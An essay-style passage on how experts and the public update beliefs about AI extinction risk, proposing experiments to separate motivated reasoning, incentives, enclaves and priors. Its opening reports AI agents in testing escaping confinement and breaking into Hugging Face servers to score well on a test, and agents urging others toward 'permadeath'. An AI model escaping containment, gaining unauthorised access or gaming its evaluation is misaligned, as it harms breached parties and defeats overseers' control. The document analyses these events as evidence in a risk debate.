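In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, saw this as clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. But Hobbhahn was already worried about AI. The reaction of the skeptics in the 2023 study would be more informative, because they had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory.

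The break-in was partly the kind of event they had in mind. Their leading questions concerned harmful attempts by AI to gain power, lethal technologies, and whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The agents escaped confinement and gained unauthorized access. But Mother Jones presents the attack as an example of AI putting good test scores ahead of its designers' wishes, which falls well short of trying to take over. CBS News also reports that some agents pressed others to accept "permadeath" for the good of the "collective", which would be strange if they were determined to survive.

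A worried reader could answer that the case is alarming because the agents sought access to other computers when their goal was only to score well on a test, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. A skeptic might accept this and still doubt that such a system could kill everyone. The break-in is therefore strong evidence against the belief that developers can reliably contain their agents, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

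At least one doubter, a former software developer, reacted this way, writing in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026) that the agents had violated basic assumptions about testing software, but that many doom scenarios were still unconvincing. This isn't necessarily stubbornness, because even if evaluators had found all the abilities that the 2023 skeptics were asked about, the median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk only to 1%.

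Others rejected the alarming interpretation. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complained that people had treated the incident as if it could end the debate with skeptics. Higgins argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's claims about its products' power.

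People can reasonably doubt a company's account of its own technology, but METR and Redwood Research had also examined some of the records. Poor restrictions are also not very reassuring. Concerned participants in 2023 had argued that competition would make developers careless, and a leading company that can't keep its agents confined during a test supports that argument.

These are the reactions of individual writers. Mother Jones reports that some observers who used to be more skeptical have partly changed their views, but it does not say how many or attribute the change to the break-in. Nobody seems to have published new estimates from the 11 skeptics.

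### A talk at Harvard

Arguments can also change people's minds without any new event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections and prompting him to explain his argument, and the audience asked questions at the end.

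Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest changes among people new to the subject. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

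| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Higher | Lower | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people were responding to the arguments, because an argument should have little further effect on someone who has already taken it into account. The fall among experts means very little, since it comes from two people. The familiar groups did not start out more worried than the newcomers, so their smaller changes don't seem to come from having less room to rise.

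But the survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change the arguments caused. In the Finnish experiment on immigration, people who did nothing but fill in surveys also changed their answers. Some of the Harvard audience may have raised their estimates to be polite to the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. It also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

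The audience was also unusual, because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts the end of humanity. Their median estimate was already around 50%, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both of the evening's surveys, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond that evening. The results show that already worried people can become more worried after a talk and discussion, but not that skeptics would.

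### Who has moved, and who has not been asked?

The clearest change is that forecasters who already feared AI now expect it sooner. Superforecasters have also moved further than experts toward expecting a large impact. American liberals have become much more likely to worry that AI will end humanity, though polls can't show which individuals changed their minds.

AI researchers as a group had begun to expect faster progress before the events of 2025 and 2026. In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But the 2023 survey was almost four times as large and drew on authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may reflect who answered rather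 than researchers changing their minds.

Counting public admissions of error has a similar problem, because it will exaggerate how many people have changed their minds. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A forecaster who shortens a timeline by three years has an urgent message and a large audience, but one who keeps the same timeline after looking at the same evidence has little to announce.

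No published survey seems to have followed the same accelerationists, AI ethics researchers or people who see AI as a normal technology through 2025 and 2026. No one has published new estimates of extinction risk from the participants in the 2022 tournament either. Their tournament estimates predate most of the evidence, so they can't show whether the participants ignored it.

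## What tests could tell the competing explanations apart?

New estimates from the 2022 tournament's participants would show whether they had changed their minds, but not why. A skeptic who has hardly moved might be protecting a reputation, or might have expected most of what has happened. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need situations in which the explanations predict different behavior. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other applies.

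| Test | Identity | Money, status or comfort | Enclave | Priors and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary only the motive | People judge the same evidence differently when their group's approval depends on it | They judge it differently when their pay or pride depends on it | No difference | No difference |
| Pay for accuracy | The gap shrinks, if people can control the bias | The gap shrinks, if the payment outweighs their other interests | The gap stays, unless people look outside the group for answers | The gap stays |
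| Compare promised and actual changes of mind | People move less than promised after news their group dislikes | They move less than promised after news that could cost them something | They move as promised, once they hear the news and believe it | They move as promised |
| Compare movement with uncertainty | Beliefs drift toward the group's view | Beliefs drift toward the convenient view | Beliefs drift if members forget that their news is filtered | No drift, if people judge their sources correctly |
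| Change people's company | Views follow the group whose approval matters | Views follow pay and status, whoever people talk to | Views move toward those of outsiders after regular contact | Views change only as far as new information warrants |

Most results would show how much an explanation contributes rather than whether it is right. Researchers have tried versions of these tests on other topics, but the versions for AI communities are still proposals.

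### Vary the motive and nothing else

Before researchers try to change participants' motives, they need to know what the participants believe, what they have already read and how far they trust the source. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study of climate change and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3. Two of the Republicans had read it before, so it doesn't change their beliefs. The gap between the parties' averages grows from 38 percentage points to 55, although nobody has interpreted the evidence in a biased way. AI professionals will have read many of the published reports in their field, so a test on them needs evidence that no participant has seen.

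With these measurements, researchers can calculate what an unbiased reader would believe after seeing the evidence. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased benchmark and found that more analytic people came closer to it. People might say they distrust a source only because they dislike what it found, so it is safer to ask about trust before revealing the finding.

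Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids the problem of differing priors by asking people about their own guesses. In one question, participants learn that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then guess the rate for 2016, choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Next they receive a message, for example that the answer is higher than their guess. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants estimate the chance that it came from True News.

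An honest reasoner should learn nothing about the source from the message. If Dana guesses 50, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the true rate is higher. She should therefore expect True News to say "higher" half the time, and Fake News too, since it says "higher" whenever the rate is lower. The likelihood ratio is 1, regardless of Dana's politics or how bad her guess is. But if she would like to blame Obama for crime, she may find "higher" more believable than "lower".

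About 1,000 Americans took part in 2018. They thought messages that favored their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favored the other party. Their ratings of messages about neutral facts, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The partisan bias was clear on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later.

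A 9-point bias is small for a single message. If Dana thinks friendly messages are 54.5% likely to be true and unfriendly ones 45.5%, she treats an uninformative friendly message as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.2. But ten such messages would multiply her odds by about six.

This is some of the best evidence that people bend information toward a political conclusion, though participants may not have reported their guesses honestly. If Dana reported a guess of 50 but expected a higher rate, the message "higher" would be a good sign that the source was True News. Thaler checked for this and concluded that misreporting was unlikely to explain the results.

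The experiment also doesn't show why people preferred their party's answer, because wanting to fit in and wanting to have been right all along would have the same effect. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must manipulate the motives themselves. Merola argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

Some motives may be impossible to detect. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) showed that, under one natural model of motives, every biased person has an honest counterpart who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose Max would honestly put a risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, but wishful thinking halves his odds to 1 to 8, or 11%. He then weighs every report correctly. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves him to odds of 3 to 8, or 27%. It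 would move an honest person who started at 11% to the same place, so their responses to later evidence can't reveal which of them was wishful.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that a motive like Max's does less harm in the long run, because enough evidence will lead people to agree despite it. For existential catastrophes, however, that evidence may come too late.

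Little and Nunnari's own test is meant to detect motives that affect how people treat new information. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people learn two things makes no difference to what they end up believing, but a motive can make the order matter. People who already know that their party supports a law may dismiss an argument against it, while people who read the argument first don't yet know that it conflicts with their party's position.

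They tried this on 1,500 Americans, using six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show either Democrats in favor and Republicans against, or the reverse. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to support a proposition if they saw politicians from their own party supporting it rather than opposing it. But this effect was no larger when people learned about the politicians before reading an argument, and the results rule out an increase of even one point. People seem to have treated their party as a trusted source without letting it distort how they read the argument.

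In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposition, offered a bonus for persuasiveness and did not mention parties. People assigned to argue in favor ended up more supportive than those assigned to argue against, by about 7 points if they learned their side after reading about the proposition and about 12 if they learned it before.

Having to argue a side therefore affected people's reading more than party loyalty did. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. If so, the same may be true of advocates on every side of the AI debate. But the participants argued about fairly neutral proposals. Those who learned their side early also had two chances to move toward it, when they learned it and when they wrote their argument, so selective reading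 may explain only part of the difference.

In the proposed AI test, researchers would give members of each camp an unpublished report on an AI incident. Either before or after participants read it, researchers would tell them that a leader of their own camp found it either alarming or reassuring. To do this truthfully, researchers would need a report that leaders within each camp disagreed about. Thaler's question would also work for any AI fact with a checkable number, such as how often a model deceived its testers in an unpublished evaluation.

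If the leader's opinion had the same effect in either order, that would count against identity-protective cognition in that camp, though not against a motive like Max's. If it had more effect when it came first, priors and trust couldn't fully explain the result. Nor could filtered information, because everyone would have read the same report. Money needs a separate test, in which researchers offer randomly chosen participants a bonus for arguing persuasively that the incident was harmless, and tell them about it either before or after they read the report.

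### Pay people to be right

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to set other motives aside. It has reduced partisan differences in how people read tables about gun control and answer factual quizzes, but it doesn't always remove them. Thaler's participants could improve their chance of a $10 bonus by being accurate, and they still favored their own party's messages. The study had no unpaid group, so we don't know whether the bias would have been larger without the bonus.

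The payment has to be set so that participants expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. Under Thaler's rule, someone who says a message has probability p of being true earns 100 × (1 − (1 − p)²) points if it is true and 100 × (1 − p²) points if it is false. A participant who really thinks the probability is 70% can expect 79 points for saying so, 75 for saying 50% and 70 for saying 100%.

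This rule fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to receive points if it happened. People would therefore do best by reporting zero risk, whatever they believed. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% would earn 96 points for saying so if humanity survived, but 100 points for saying zero.

A version of this test about AI would have to pay for accurate answers to questions that can be settled soon, such as how a new model will score on a particular safety test. A random half of each camp would receive a large bonus for accuracy, and the other half a flat fee. Everyone would also answer questions on which the camps have no stake, to show how much people improve just by being more careful. Researchers should record what participants look up, because a bonus might lead members of a closed community to consult sources they usually ignore.

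If paying people for correct answers narrowed the gap between camps without anyone looking things up, and answers to neutral questions improved too little to explain this, priors and trust could not explain the whole gap. If the gap stayed the same, that would count against the idea that people only say what their camp wants to hear. It would be weaker evidence against motives in general, because someone who has sincerely come to believe something for the sake of friends or income would also bet on it, and because a bonus of a few hundred dollars is small compared with the value of a career.

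### Ask people in advance how they would change their minds

Researchers can ask forecasters beforehand how much an event should change their minds, rather than deciding this themselves. Suppose Lena puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, and that the risk would be 20% if this happened. To be consistent, she must put the risk at about 5.7% if it doesn't happen, because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10%. Her estimates also imply a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so the event should move her odds of a catastrophe from 1:9 to 1:4.

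The event happens, and Lena reports a risk of 11%. She has moved one percentage point instead of the ten she promised, as if the likelihood ratio were only about 1.1. Her prior can't explain the shortfall, because she had already taken it into account when she made the promise.

The closest existing test is Lilley and Wheaton's *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (2024), which surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues. For climate change, participants guessed how many of the past 20 years were among the hottest on record. Some then learned that the answer was 19 and gave their opinions on climate change, while others said what their opinions would be if the answer were 19. A control group gave their opinions without hearing any figure.

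Across the nine issues, when people imagined that a fact was true, the opinions they said they would hold were quite different from the control group's. People who learned that the fact really was true gave much the same opinions as the control group, especially when the fact was unwelcome to their side.

Some participants gave their hypothetical opinions before learning the truth. This made them more likely to do as they had said, but only on exactly the same question. They were as biased as ever on a closely related question, and a week later much of the bias had returned on the original one too. Asking people to commit in advance may therefore be a better way to detect bias than to correct it.

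Lilley and Wheaton measured opinions rather than probabilities, and many of their questions were about policy. Someone can accept a fact about the climate without changing their mind about what the government should do. People in the hypothetical group also considered three possible figures in turn, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. But neither problem easily explains why unwelcome facts had the least effect.

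Errors that don't involve motives could also make people change their views by a different amount than they promised. Aina, Amelio and Brütt, in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found that people treat hypothetical evidence as less informative than real evidence. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) proposes that this might happen because people follow the consequences of a supposition less fully than those of a known fact. Honest forecasters should therefore tend to change their views more than they promised, which makes it more suspicious when someone changes theirs less.

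Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. People might therefore change their minds too little after a dramatic event even without motivated reasoning. Researchers can check this by comparing reactions to welcome and unwelcome events, because a general tendency to underreact should affect both.

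An AI version could build on the 2023 study, in which skeptics and concerned participants made forecasts of this kind. Researchers could question them again just before and just after each answer becomes known, so that other news has little time to affect their estimates. Researchers could also collect such forecasts now from accelerationists, AI ethics researchers and people who see AI as a normal technology.

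The camps may disagree about whether an event happened. An AI system might copy itself only because a tester had left it instructions, and Lena might deny that this counts as the event she had in mind. If she thinks there is only a 37% chance that the event occurred, 11% is the consistent answer. Her motives might have affected her judgment of what happened rather than of what it meant.

To limit such disputes, both sides should agree on exact criteria and a panel of judges before anyone knows the outcome. They should also forecast mild and severe versions of the event separately, and later give their own probability that each version occurred.

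If members of a camp changed their views as much as they had said they would, even after unwelcome news, that would be strong evidence against both identity and personal interest as causes of their resistance. If they fell short only after unwelcome news, priors and trust could not be the whole explanation. But the test can't detect bias in someone who says beforehand that she won't change her mind and then doesn't, as a member of an echo chamber might do with anything an AI company reports.

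### Compare how much beliefs move with how much people learn

When forecasters update frequently, they leave a record that researchers can check without knowing what evidence the forecasters saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest when the probability p is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. If people follow Bayes' rule from a correct starting probability, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

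Suppose somebody is waiting to see whether two coins both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and is zero once both coins have landed.

| Coins | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
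| **Average** | | **0.1875** |

If people update rationally, their average movement equals the fall in uncertainty, but the movement in a single case may not, so a single series of forecasts is weak evidence. Someone who started at 50% would have to swing between 25% and 75% eight or nine times before we could reject rational updating with 95% confidence. A single series can never show that someone moved too little, because a long run of tiny steps can be rational.

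Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all forecasts is at least 3. A change from 10% to 11% contributes 0.0001, so it would take 30,000 such changes to reach that total. The test also misses most errors in small samples. In simulations of people who gave each new signal somewhat too much weight, it detected the error 10% of the time with 10 series of forecasts, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100.

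Augenblick and Rabin then examined 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, given how much their uncertainty fell. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved about five times as much as they should have. People evidently overreact to news that has little to do with political identity, so failing this test isn't in itself a sign that someone is protecting a group.

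The same bias can also produce too much movement or too little, depending on where a person starts. If p is the current belief, the expected excess movement at each step is (2p − 1) × (p − the average next belief). Suppose a worried forecaster's estimates tend to rise by two points at a time, whatever the news. She will show too much movement if she is at 25% and too little if she is at 75%, and the test won't detect her bias if she is at exactly 50%.

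Researchers who know which conclusion a camp favors could look for drift toward it. But this simpler check often flags honest errors as bias. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 series of forecasts, the drift check flagged them 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the movement test.

Estimates of extinction risk change too little and too rarely for either method to work, so the proposed test for AI uses short-term questions. Each month, at least 100 members of each camp would forecast the answers to dozens of AI questions that will be settled within a year, and to as many questions about unrelated subjects.

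If a camp's forecasts drifted toward its usual position on AI but not on other subjects, a general weakness at forecasting couldn't explain the drift. Members' motives might be biasing their forecasts, or they might be trusting unreliable sources about AI. If their forecasts passed both tests on AI, that would count against motives that distort how they read AI news. It would be little evidence against enclaves, because people who never see a piece of evidence can still pass the movement test.

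### Change the company people keep

Researchers can test the effect of an enclave by changing whom its members talk to. The Finnish experiment on immigration randomly assigned people to like-minded or mixed groups, but no one seems to have published a similar experiment with the camps that argue about AI. In such an experiment, safety researchers, AI ethics researchers and accelerationists could meet weekly for two months, either with their own camp or in mixed groups.

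All participants would first read the same summary of the best arguments on each side. They would estimate AI risk before the first meeting, after the last one and six months later. A random half would know that their group would see their answers, and the rest would answer privately. The study would need dozens of groups, not just many participants. Some groups could also practice arguing for the view they reject, which Little and Nunnari suggest as a way to reduce polarization.

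If mixed and like-minded groups ended up with the same estimates, that would count against the enclave explanation, at least over a few months. If only the mixed groups converged, who was in the group must have mattered, because everyone started with the same summary. If their members converged only when others would see their answers, they were probably seeking approval or avoiding an argument rather than responding to what they had heard.

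Researchers can't assign people to employers, but they can follow people who change jobs. The panel survey that covered the same experts in 2025 and 2026 could include questions in each round about where they work and whether they own shares in AI companies.

A lottery would better separate a job's influence on people's views from their reasons for taking it. An AI safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them at random. Suppose the winners and losers both start with an average risk estimate of 20%, and two years later the winners average 30% and the losers 23%. The fellowship would then have raised the winners' average estimate by about 7 percentage points.

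This would not show that the winners had become biased, because they might have learned something true that the losers hadn't. Following the winners after they leave would help distinguish the two, since views that depend on a salary should weaken when the salary stops, while knowledge should last. If the winners' views never differed from the losers', despite their new pay, friends and sources of information, that would count against all three as influences on belief. The camps would then differ mainly because of who joins them.

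### Answer each person's own reasons

People may also disagree because nobody has answered the particular arguments that persuaded them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this on conspiracy theories in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. On average, their belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and it was still lower two months later.

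This counts against the idea that evidence can't change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. But belief fell by only about a fifth, so most of it remained, and missing information was probably not the sole reason people held it.

The proposed test for AI would ask participants to explain why they think a catastrophe is likely or unlikely, then have them discuss their reasons with a language model that presents the best opposing case. Experts from both sides would check the model's facts. One comparison group would discuss an unrelated subject, and another would hear more arguments for the view they already held. The last group matters because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. If the model could push people equally well in either direction, the changes in their views would show that it was persuasive, but not that they had lacked information.

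The model should also stay civil. Kim found in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* that both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded partisans when nothing stirred up their feelings. Some participants should hear the same arguments from a human expert, because people may distrust an AI system on this subject in particular.

If accurate answers to people's own reasons hardly moved either camp, that would be evidence against the simplest enclave explanation, which is that members just haven't heard the other side. The 2023 study already provides some evidence against that explanation for skeptics. If the camps instead moved much closer together and stayed there, it would be hard to argue that identity or money had kept them apart.
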